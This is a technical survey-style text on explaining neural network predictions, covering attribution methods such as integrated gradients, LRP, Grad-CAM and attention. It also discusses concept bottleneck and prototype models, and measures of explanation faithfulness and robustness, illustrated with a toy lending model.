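| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | not in units of the score |
| Gradient times input | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) | 1.01 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) | 1.01 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0.5) | (0.02, 0.49) | (0, 0.51) | 0.51, the rise from the baseline |
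| LRP, basic rule | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) | 1.01 |
| LRP, ε = 0.01 | (0.50, 0.49) | (0, 0.99) | 0.99 |

The lines from (0, 0) to the two applicants run close together on opposite sides of the border between the two regions, so integrated gradients adds up only income gradients along one line and only savings gradients along the other. The lines from (0, 0.5) both stay almost entirely in the region where savings are higher, so the two attributions are nearly the same. Both versions are complete, and one is steadier here only because of its baseline.

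### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, shows which areas of a picture supported a class. It works on convolutional networks, whose layers produce feature maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers showing how strongly the network detected some pattern at each position. The user chooses a layer, usually the last convolutional one, and the method computes

heat at position p = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(p) )

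where Aₖ(p) is the value of feature map k at position p. The weight αₖ is the average, over all positions, of the gradient of the class score with respect to map k. Maps that tend to raise the score get positive weights, and the final ReLU removes areas that count against the class. Software then enlarges the small grid to the size of the picture.

Grad-CAM assumes that a position in the chosen layer still corresponds to the same place in the picture. It doesn't divide the score among pixels. The lending model has no spatial layout, but its two hidden units can serve as feature maps with one position each. Both weights are then 1, and the heat is 0.01 + 1.00 = 1.01. This equals the score but doesn't separate the contributions of income and savings.

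Averaging the gradient can hide contributions. Suppose a feature map has the value 2 at two positions, and the gradient is +1 at one and −1 at the other. The average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM leaves both positions blank, even though one raised the score about as much as the other lowered it. HiResCAM, a later variant, avoids this by multiplying the gradient and the feature map position by position.

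### Relevance propagation in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are not piecewise linear, so the region formula doesn't apply to them. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and combine information from different tokens in a step called attention. For each token, the network computes a matching score zᵢ with every token i that the first token may draw on. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights aᵢ that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average Σ aᵢvᵢ, where the value vᵢ is the information taken from token i.

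The basic LRP rule divides a weighted sum with fixed weights. In attention, the network computes both the weights and the values from the input, so it isn't obvious which of them should receive the relevance. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, compare two answers. CP-LRP, from 2022, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives half of each product aᵢvᵢ's relevance to the weight and half to the value. It then passes the weights' share back through the softmax with the rule

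R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · ( R(aᵢ) − aᵢ Σₖ R(aₖ) )

and splits the result equally again between the two quantities whose product is the matching score. In practice, a program can do all this in one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies the method to forecasting models, computes it as the input times a gradient with modified local rules.

Splitting a product's relevance equally between its two factors makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. You et al. show this for 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. The function and its gradients are the same in both cases.

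They also compared both methods with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one feature is removed. On BERT, a 2018 language model that they trained to classify film reviews, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did. Ignoring the path through the attention weights helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be more useful in the early ones. But AttnLRP had done better in earlier tests that insert or delete many features in order of importance.

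Leave-one-out is not a neutral standard either. Setting applicant A's income to zero lowers the score by only 0.01, because savings then determine the score, and setting savings to zero changes nothing. The attributions are therefore (0.01, 0), which leaves 1.00 of the score unexplained. You et al. show that the two relevance methods answer different questions, but their results don't establish which is more faithful.

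LRP for transformers has changed repeatedly since *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used it to score a translation model's attention heads, the parallel units that carry out the attention step. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations left out the feed-forward blocks between attention steps. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) identifies another gap in how LRP treats token positions. An "LRP explanation" of a language model is therefore hard to interpret unless its author names the version.

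### Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights look like a ready-made explanation because they are positive, they add up to 1, and the model uses them. A reader who sees a weight of 0.9 on one word will probably conclude that the word mattered most.

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued against this reading. As Sarpong and Commey summarise the critique, quite different attention weights can produce the same or nearly the same prediction. In the formula, for example, if two tokens both have the value 2, the weighted average is 2 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9.

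Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year. They defended attention as one plausible explanation, without claiming it was the only one, and proposed testing whether the model could plausibly produce an alternative attention pattern. Their reply is persuasive because the model computes attention weights from the input, so other weights that would give the same output may be ones the model would never produce.

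Attention weights also leave out the values they multiply, a separate problem that the reply doesn't remove. Suppose one token has weight 0.9 and value 0.1, and another has weight 0.1 and value 5. The first contributes 0.09 to the average and the second contributes 0.50, so ranking them by attention puts them in the wrong order. Sundararajan and colleagues made a related point in 2017 about an older type of network, in which words could also influence the output through the network's memory.

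Attention rollout tries to trace influence through the whole network by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. It first averages each matrix with the identity matrix to account for information that bypasses attention. You et al. object that rollout still ignores the values and the feed-forward blocks. They also cite earlier research in which transformers performed surprisingly well with fixed attention patterns that didn't depend on the input, which suggests that other parts of the network account for much of the performance.

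In 2026, Sarpong and Commey treated raw attention as insufficient and named rollout and relevance propagation as the standard methods for transformers. Attention weights accurately describe where one step of the computation got its information. To find out which words raised the score, a user has to trace that information through the rest of the network.

### Recent comparisons

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 attribution methods, including the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and Grad-CAM, on five image classifiers, including a transformer. It measured how many pixels provably stayed important or unimportant under small changes to the image, whether the heat maps picked out the right picture in a grid of several, and how far the model's confidence fell when the highest-ranked pixels were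 deleted.

LRP and RISE had the best balance across these tests. RISE is a black-box method that covers random parts of the image and records the model's scores, so a method could do well without access to the model's internals. The comparison split each heat map into its top pixels and the rest, so it tested how well the methods rank pixels. A method gained nothing from accounting exactly for the model's score.

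## Models whose explanation is part of the computation

Engineers can design a model to compute its output from parts that people can inspect, such as a curve for each feature or a score for each named concept, instead of explaining a finished network. Such models seem to be the interpretable alternative that Rudin asked for. Their explanations are often called faithful by construction because the parts shown to the user do produce the output, but this does not guarantee that the parts mean what their names and pictures suggest.

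### Additive models

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The user sees one graph per feature and can read off how much each feature adds to any score. The curves can have any shape, but the effect of one feature can't depend on another. The lending model breaks this rule, because savings count only when they exceed income, and no sum of two curves can reproduce that. If income and savings vary independently and evenly between 0 and 2, the additive model with the smallest average squared error is

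f(x₁, x₂) = 2/3 + x₁²/4 + x₂²/4

Applicant A (income 1.01, savings 1.00) gets 0.255 from income and 0.250 from savings. Applicant B, with the two values swapped, gets 0.250 from income and 0.255 from savings, so the explanation hardly changes. But an applicant with 0.9 on both inputs now scores 1.07 and gets a loan that the original model would refuse. Adding a term for the pair of features would fix this, but the user would then have to read a two-dimensional map.

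If the bank adopted the additive model for its decisions, the curves would explain every decision exactly. They could still mislead when features are correlated. Suppose every past applicant had equal income and savings. The bank could then add x₁ to the income curve and subtract x₂ from the savings curve without changing any past score. Savings of 1.00 would now contribute −0.75 and appear to count against the applicant.

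### Self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed self-explaining neural networks in 2018. These keep the sum but let the weights vary from input to input:

f(x) = θ₁(x)·h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)·hₖ(x)

Each hᵢ(x) is a feature or a learned concept, and θᵢ(x) is its weight for this input. The user sees the concepts with their weights.

The sum alone guarantees very little. Take income and savings as the concepts, and let the network always give income the weight f(x)/x₁ and savings the weight 0. The total is right for every applicant, and the explanation is always "income", even for applicant B. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a penalty during training:

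‖ ∇f(x) − Σ θᵢ(x)·∇hᵢ(x) ‖

The penalty is zero if the weights behave like constants near x. For applicant B, the gradient is (0, 1) and the misleading weights are (1.01, 0), so the penalty is about 1.42.

If the network used the lending model's gradients as weights, the penalty would be zero on either side of the border, but the weights would still jump between A and B. The network has to learn a smoother function than the lending model to give a stable explanation here. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola checked stability with a local Lipschitz measure, which compares the change in an explanation with the change in the input.

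### B-cos networks

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced B-cos networks in 2022. An ordinary unit computes the weighted sum w · x. A B-cos unit computes

(w · x) · |cos(x, w)|^(B−1)

where w has length 1, cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights, and B is a number above 1, such as 2. The cosine factor shrinks the output unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights, so training pushes the weights to line up with patterns in the data.

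For any one input the cosine factors are just numbers, and the whole network reduces to a single matrix that depends on the input:

f(x) = W(x) · x

The user sees each pixel's contribution to the output for a class, and the contributions add up to that output. The row of W(x) for that class can also serve as a picture of the pattern the network responded to.

This explanation leaves out how the inputs change W(x), as a single unit shows. With B = 2, w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the weighted sum is 3, the cosine is 3/5 and the output is 1.8. The linear map attributes all 1.8 to the first input and nothing to the second. But if the second input were 0, the output would be 3, so the second input lowers the output by 1.2 through its effect on W(x). Relevance methods that treat attention weights as constants similarly leave out how the inputs change those weights.

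### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design with two stages:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The network g turns the input into scores for concepts that people named in advance, such as "bone spur" or "wing color". A second network, f, predicts the answer from those scores alone. The user can see the scores and correct them. A radiologist who decides that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can change that score, and f recalculates the arthritis grade. Changing a score is called an intervention.

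Koh and colleagues trained the two stages in several ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, g is trained first, and f then learns from g's predictions. Joint training adjusts both stages at once, so the concept scores can change in ways that improve the final answer.

The constraint had little effect on accuracy. On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labeled attributes, the joint model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 24.0% for the independent model and 17.5% for an ordinary network. The joint model's error was slightly lower than the ordinary network's (0.418 against 0.441) when grading arthritis from knee x-rays with ten concepts. The concept scores were also accurate, with an average error of about 3% on the birds.

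### What a concept score can carry

A concept score is usually a probability, so it can carry more information than whether the concept is present. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates the problem with cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail. Suppose g gives cats 0.9 for fur and 0.8 for tail, and gives dogs 0.8 and 0.9. Every concept prediction is right, and f can separate the species by checking which score is higher. A user who reads "yes" for both concepts can't see that f is doing this. If the user confirms that a dog has fur by setting that score to 1, the fur score exceeds the tail score and the answer changes to "cat".

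Researchers call this information leakage. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, measured it on the knee x-rays by training models with only one concept each. They compared these with an "oracle" that predicted the grade from the true value of the same concept. The oracle's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, hardly worse than the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. The true value of one concept couldn't have supported that accuracy, so the concept score must have carried other information about the grade. Independently trained models performed about as well as the oracle.

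Margeloiu and colleagues also used integrated gradients and similar methods to see which pixels affected each bird concept. The maps for "leg color" did not highlight the leg, even in the independent model. The team acknowledges that the maps themselves may be at fault, so this is weaker evidence. Another explanation is that Koh and colleagues had given all birds of a species the same concept labels in the training data, so a network can get the leg color right by recognising the species from its head.

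Separate training doesn't always prevent leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained g to recognise just those two digits. The correct concept values were therefore "no" for every image. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only g's two outputs. Without leakage it would have been right 50% of the time, but it reached 69%. The probability g gives for "4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and that distance is related to which other digit the image shows.

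Missing concepts make leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task where the answer is yes if at least two of three independent concepts are true, and gave a joint model only two of the concepts. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A model that used only the true values of two concepts could reach an AUC of at most 0.875, but the joint model reached 0.999.

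Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't hurt accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Several groups have proposed ways to measure leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes one and tests it mainly on synthetic data.

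However, a model can have a low leakage score because it doesn't use its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs by how much more their predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts do. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers, scored 0.098. ECBM, which predicts the answer from the image instead, scored 0.002. Each figure comes from a single training run.

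### Blocking leakage or using it

The obvious remedy is to pass only yes or no to the second stage. In Havasi and colleagues' version, called a hard bottleneck, f cannot distinguish cats from dogs with the same fur and tail values. Hard bottlenecks lose accuracy when the concept list is incomplete, so Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed yes/no concepts that the model learns. They also let each concept prediction depend on the earlier ones, so that the model can learn, for example, that fur rules out scales. A completeness score measures the share of the available information about the answer that the named concepts contain, so the user can see how much the model needs the side channel.

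Mahinpei and colleagues had already warned that hard concepts can leak too. On the digits, even a modest number of random, meaningless yes/no concepts captured a good deal of information about the images. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) keep the probabilities and try to remove the leaked information with Monte-Carlo dropout, which switches off random units in each of many runs and averages the results.

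Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that designers should stop trying to eliminate leakage, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model confined to them will be inaccurate. He tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A leaky model had 500 unlabeled units beside the 22 concept scores, and an extra training term rewarded it for correct answers when the true concept values replaced its predicted ones. It identified 73.3% of the birds, while a strict, independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6%. The two models had almost the same concept accuracy, and corrections from a user helped the leaky model more.

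Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the final-stage weights of the leaky and strict models. On average, 4.3 of a species' five largest weights fell on the same concepts in both models when the leaky model was trained with the extra term, and only 2.0 did without it. Two strict models trained from different random starts shared 4.5. He concludes that common measures give no reason to call a well-trained leaky model less interpretable.

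The evidence on interventions is persuasive, and it shows that leakage doesn't always make corrections useless. The comparison of weights is less persuasive. The five largest weights may match while hundreds of smaller ones together have a large effect on predictions, and a gain of almost 26 percentage points suggests that they do. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a strict model can't fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. But a strict model's predictions, including its many wrong ones, follow entirely from the concept scores it displays. Users who choose the more accurate model therefore give up a full explanation of its predictions.

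The accuracy a strict bottleneck loses therefore depends mostly on its concept list. Some developers now use other models to generate the list, but Espinosa Zarlenga notes that the resulting bottlenecks still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks in their developers' own tests.

### Prototype networks

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing its parts with stored examples. In the best-known one, ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, each prototype is the internal representation of a patch from a training image. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, give the similarity between a prototype p and the representation z of one location in a new image as

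s(z, p) = log( (‖z − p‖ + 1) / (‖z − p‖ + ε) )

where ε is a small positive constant. If ε is 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 at distance 0, 2.4 at distance 0.1 and 0.7 at distance 1. The network keeps each prototype's highest similarity anywhere in the image, and a final layer turns these numbers into class scores. The user sees pairs of patches, for example the head of the bird in the photograph beside the head of a training bird.

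Hoffmann and colleagues point out that this display is useful only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. They used the bird photographs to test whether the network rates patches as similar when people don't, and the reverse.

They looked for patches that match for the network but not for a person by searching for changes to correctly classified images that would move a prototype's best match elsewhere. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In one example, the network matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in the photograph. After the change, it found an even stronger match on the bird's stomach, although the photograph looked the same and the predicted species was still correct. On 200 images per network, the attack moved the best match of at least one of the five strongest prototypes in 99.5% of cases for one network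 and 93.0% for another.

To test the other direction, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training images for 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, a compression that leaves faint artefacts. Test accuracy was 80% to 82% when the test images had the same compression and 45% to 50% when they didn't. Similarity scores also dropped sharply on uncompressed copies, even though people would see almost no difference between the two versions. The networks had learned to use the artefacts, but the explanations still showed one patch of bird beside another. Users can see from a pair of patches that the network rated them as similar, but not in what respect.

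Retraining helped in both cases. Training on perturbed images cut the attack's success rate to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for one network and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the other. Compressing random training images from every species brought accuracy on uncompressed photographs back to 76–78% and made the similarity scores steadier, but didn't completely remove the problem.

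Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, cite another attack that changes a prototype classifier's explanation while keeping its output. They also describe a common theory that a gap between explanation and prediction makes explanations easy to attack, and they leave open whether models that learn both together close it. ProtoPNet's arithmetic has no such gap, since the stomach did produce the high similarity and that number did go into the class score. The mistake was inferring "this looks like a head" from a small distance between internal representations. Anyone can see that mistake on a bird, but Hoffmann and colleagues are more concerned about medical images, where a doctor using the network to learn about a disease may not notice that a match makes no sense.

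## Measuring whether an explanation is faithful and whether it is robust

Faithfulness and robustness need separate tests because an explanation can have one without the other. The program that prints "income decided" for every applicant is robust but not faithful. The lending model's gradient is faithful in the narrow sense that it gives the score's exact rate of change, but it isn't robust, because it flips at the kink, the line where income equals savings and the network switches formulas.

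Explanations should sometimes change between similar inputs. The lending model responds to income on one side of the kink and to savings on the other, so an explanation of what a small raise would do has to change there. There is less reason to change the explanation of how two nearly identical applicants each reached 1.01. Some instability comes from the explanation method rather than the model. Subhash and colleagues note that robustness depends partly on how sharply the model's function curves, but that an explanation can also vary faster than the function it describes.

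### Deletion and retraining

Researchers have no known correct account of what a large network computes to check an explanation against, so they test faithfulness indirectly. A deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with those the attribution ranks highest, and records the model's score after each removal. If the ranking is right, the score should fall quickly, so a lower curve of scores counts as better.

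Applicant A has an income score of 1.01 and a savings score of 1.00. If removing a feature means setting it to zero, the model's outputs are 1.01, 1.00 and 0 when income is removed first, and 1.01, 1.01 and 0 when savings are removed first. The average heights of the two curves are 0.753 and 0.758, so the test barely distinguishes an explanation that credits income from one that credits savings. Either feature can replace the other with almost no change in the output, but a test that removes one at a time can't show this.

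Deletion also creates inputs unlike any in the training data. A photograph full of grey holes may lower a classifier's confidence because it looks strange, even if the holes cover nothing important. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) tests deal with this by deleting the top-ranked features from every example and training a new model on what is left, so that the holes are a normal part of its training data. The tests then measure how much accuracy falls.

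However, a retraining test measures the accuracy of a new model rather than the one being explained. If income and savings nearly always rise and fall together, a bank could delete income from its records and train an equally accurate model on savings. The test would then rate income as unimportant, even if the original model used only income. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is most faithful.

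### Infidelity

An attribution can also serve as a forecast of how the score will change. Yeh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, proposed a measure called infidelity, which is the average squared error of that forecast:

INFD = E[ ( φ · I − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

Here φ is the attribution and I is a random perturbation, a list of the amount to subtract from each input. The product φ · I is the drop in score that the attribution predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. Lower infidelity means a more faithful explanation.

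The result depends on which perturbations the researcher chooses, so *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes the distribution of perturbations an explicit part of the measure. For applicant A, suppose each perturbation cuts either income or savings, with equal probability and always by the same amount.

| Explanation of A's score | Infidelity, cuts of 0.005 | Infidelity, cuts of 0.5 |
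|---|---|---|
| Gradient (1, 0) | 0 | 0.120 |
| Linear fit (0.53, 0.47) | 0.0000055 | 0.060 |
| (0.02, 0) | 0.000012 | 0 |

The gradient is exact for small cuts but the worst of the three explanations for large ones. When income falls by 0.5, the gradient predicts that the score will drop by 0.5, but it drops by only 0.01 because savings then determine the score. The explanation (0.02, 0) predicts the effects of both large cuts exactly, because the perturbation *I*, chosen this way, never lowers income and savings together. If both fell by 0.5, the score would drop by 0.5, but this explanation would predict a drop of 0.01.

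The linear fit has the same slopes as a gradient averaged over noisy copies of the applicant, and for large cuts it has half the infidelity of the plain gradient. This matches a more general finding by Yeh and colleagues that making an explanation more robust to small changes in the input can also lower its infidelity, if done appropriately.

### Randomisation tests

An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, based two tests on this requirement. ("Saliency map" is another name for a heat map of attributions.)

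The model parameter test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working down to the input. After each step, it compares the new heat map with the original. Another version randomises only one layer at a time. The data test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise its training images. In the experiments, it got more than 95% of them right but did no better than chance on new images. If its heat maps look like those of the properly trained network, the maps can't be showing how images relate to labels.

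Adebayo and colleagues ran the parameter test on Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and on small networks that recognise digits or items of clothing. They ran the data test on the small networks. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, also failed.

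The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how the maps were compared. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the maps also stayed similar by a rank correlation that ignored the signs of the attributions. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

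The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a white digit on black, every background pixel is zero and gets zero credit, whatever the weights are. The rest of the map therefore has the shape of the digit even if the network has learned nothing.

Convolutional networks can also produce outlines without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the picture, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends on the filter's weights and on which of the nearby ReLUs are on. In an even area, the same nearby ReLUs are on for every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient. An edge detector, which uses no model, gave pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. People who see a bird's outline in a heat map may conclude that the network recognised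 the bird when the map shows only where the edges are.

The methods that failed these tests had done very well on other common measures, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Developers still use the parameter test on new designs, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

### What randomisation tests can't establish

Passing a randomisation test is weak evidence of faithfulness. A program that used the network's weights to generate random noise would pass, because any change to the weights would produce different noise.

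A faithful explanation can also fail the randomisation test. Applicant A's two hidden units have the values 0.01 and 1.00, and the network adds them with weights of 1. If random numbers v₁ and v₂ replace those weights, the units contribute 0.01·v₁ and 1.00·v₂. The second unit still contributes more unless v₁ is over 100 times as large as v₂. An explanation that ranks the second unit first is therefore almost always right both before and after the randomisation, but it fails the test because its ranking doesn't change.

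The results of randomisation tests also depend on technical choices. Including or ignoring the signs of the attributions changed the result for integrated gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that methods which don't alter the gradients on the backward pass were sensitive to random weights, but it warned that the randomisation technique matters. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, the maps from before and after randomisation were more similar when measured by ordinary correlation than by rank correlation.

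Adebayo and colleagues acknowledged that a map that doesn't depend on the weights may still reflect the network's architecture, and they offered the tests as a way to rule out methods for particular tasks. None of these objections affects the conclusion that such a map can't help anyone debug the weights.

### An impossibility theorem

Loan applicants often want to know whether raising a certain feature would raise their score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a large class of attribution methods can't reliably answer this kind of question. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its average score over the baseline. A method is linear, in the paper's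 sense, if each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own curve when the model is a sum of one curve per feature.

Two lenders that use only income show how the proof works. The first returns the income x as its score. The second returns 3x for incomes up to 0.5 and 2 − x above that. Both give a score of 0 to an applicant with no income and 1 to an applicant with an income of 1. With zero as the baseline, completeness requires the second applicant's attribution to be 1 − 0 = 1 for both lenders. But a little more income would raise the first lender's score and lower the second's, and an applicant who sees only the attribution can't tell which lender produced it.

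The theorem generalises this example. A user has two hypotheses about how the score behaves when feature j moves by up to δ from its present value, and applies any rule they like to the attribution to choose between them. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest probability of choosing the second hypothesis over all the models for which that hypothesis is true, and its specificity is the same for the first hypothesis. Then

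sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip, which ignores the model altogether, already reaches 1. The theorem has two conditions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the present one, and the baseline gives some weight to values in that range that are more than δ away.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to continue either hypothesis outside the neighbourhood with a function made of two linear pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, and linear models don't.

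The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether the score is sensitive to a feature if the neighbourhood is small enough. Integrated gradients and SHAP can fail even then, because they also depend on what the model does far away, at the baseline. With a zero baseline, for example, applicant A's savings have a Shapley value of 0.50, but a small increase in savings wouldn't change the score.

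The theorem covers only the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied how often a user would go wrong with ordinary models. For the simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a normal distribution, they showed that for a range of baselines the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. To find the right answers, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and at detecting whether a feature mattered. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

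The theorem limits what people can infer from attributions that satisfy completeness and linearity. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. They propose instead defining the question precisely and then querying the model at the changed inputs. An applicant can find out what a higher income would do by submitting one. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem differently, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Completeness and linearity don't support that claim, since integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both.

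### Measures of robustness

A robustness measure compares the explanations of two similar inputs. Some measures use only the order of the features:

- Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked features that the two explanations have in common.
- Rank correlation, such as Spearman's or Kendall's, compares the whole order. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

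Other measures use the attributions themselves. Maximum sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed, is the largest change in the explanation Φ within a radius r of the input:

max ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

The local Lipschitz measure, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used on self-explaining networks, is the largest value near x of the ratio

‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

Applicant B has the same two numbers as applicant A, but swapped. The distance between the two applicants is √(0.01² + 0.01²), or 0.01414.

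| | Gradient | Shapley values, zero baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | (1, 0) | (0.51, 0.50) |
| Applicant B | (0, 1) | (0.50, 0.51) |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | −1 | −1 |
| Change in the explanation | 1.414 | 0.01414 |
| Lipschitz ratio | 100 | 1 |

The right measure depends on what people see of the explanation. The top-1 overlap suits a bank that shows its customers only the main reason, and a distance suits an auditor who reads the numbers themselves. The choice of k in the top-k overlap also matters, since the top-2 overlap is always 1 when there are only two features.

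The gradient's Lipschitz ratio has no upper limit. If the two applicants had scores of 1.001 and 1.000, the gradients would still differ by 1.414, but the ratio would be 1,000, and it keeps growing as the points approach the kink. Yeh and colleagues preferred maximum sensitivity partly because it stays finite as long as the attributions do. Applicant A is about 0.0071 from the kink, so the gradient's maximum sensitivity is 0 for any smaller radius and 1.414 for any larger one. Yeh and colleagues also pointed out that a constant explanation has a perfect maximum sensitivity of 0, even if it is nonsensical.

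Relative stability compares percentage changes, so that features measured in large units don't dominate. The input version divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the input. Between A and B, both Shapley values change by about 2% and both inputs by about 1%, so the ratio is about 2. The percentage change from a gradient entry of 0 is undefined, so software has to add a small constant or skip the entry. The output version divides by the change in the model's output. A and B have the same score, so the divisor is zero and even the slight change in the Shapley values counts as extreme instability. That would be right only if explanations should never change unless the score does.

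Researchers also use rank correlation to compare different methods on the same input. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. This result doesn't measure robustness, because the input and the model stayed the same.

### Worst-case and random changes

An explanation can be stable under most small changes to the input and still change sharply under others. If an analyst picks random points within 0.01414 of applicant A, about 20% of them are on the other side of the kink, so the gradient changes by 0.28 on average but by 1.414 in the worst case.

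With d inputs, a random step typically moves only about 1/√d of its length in any particular direction, so it has to be about √d times as long as a well-aimed step to reach the same kink. Random noise is therefore a reasonable model of a blurry camera or a rounding error, but a poor model of an attacker who can choose the direction.

Papers don't always distinguish an estimate of worst-case sensitivity from a proven bound on it. Maximum sensitivity is defined as the largest change in an explanation within a given radius of the input, but Yeh and colleagues estimate it by randomly sampling points in that radius and keeping the largest change they find. No sample can exceed the true maximum, so the estimate is a lower bound, and in high dimensions it may be far too low. Proving an upper bound requires a certificate, which is a guarantee that covers every point within the radius.

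### A hierarchy of robustness notions

"Robust" means different things in different papers. According to Subhash and colleagues, some researchers call robustness "stability" or even "fidelity". Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* that "stability" can mean either that similar inputs get similar explanations or that an explanation stays similar after the model is retrained on new data.

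Noppel and Wressnegger sort the definitions that concern changes to the input by two choices. A restriction states which pairs of inputs count: all pairs, pairs within a distance δ of each other, pairs that the model puts in the same class, or pairs that meet both conditions. They include the class restriction because "Why is this a cat?" and "Why is this a dog?" are different questions and may need different answers. A constraint states what must hold for every pair that counts:

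- Lipschitz: the explanations differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs.
- Similar: the explanations differ by at most a fixed amount ε.
- Equal: the explanations are the same.

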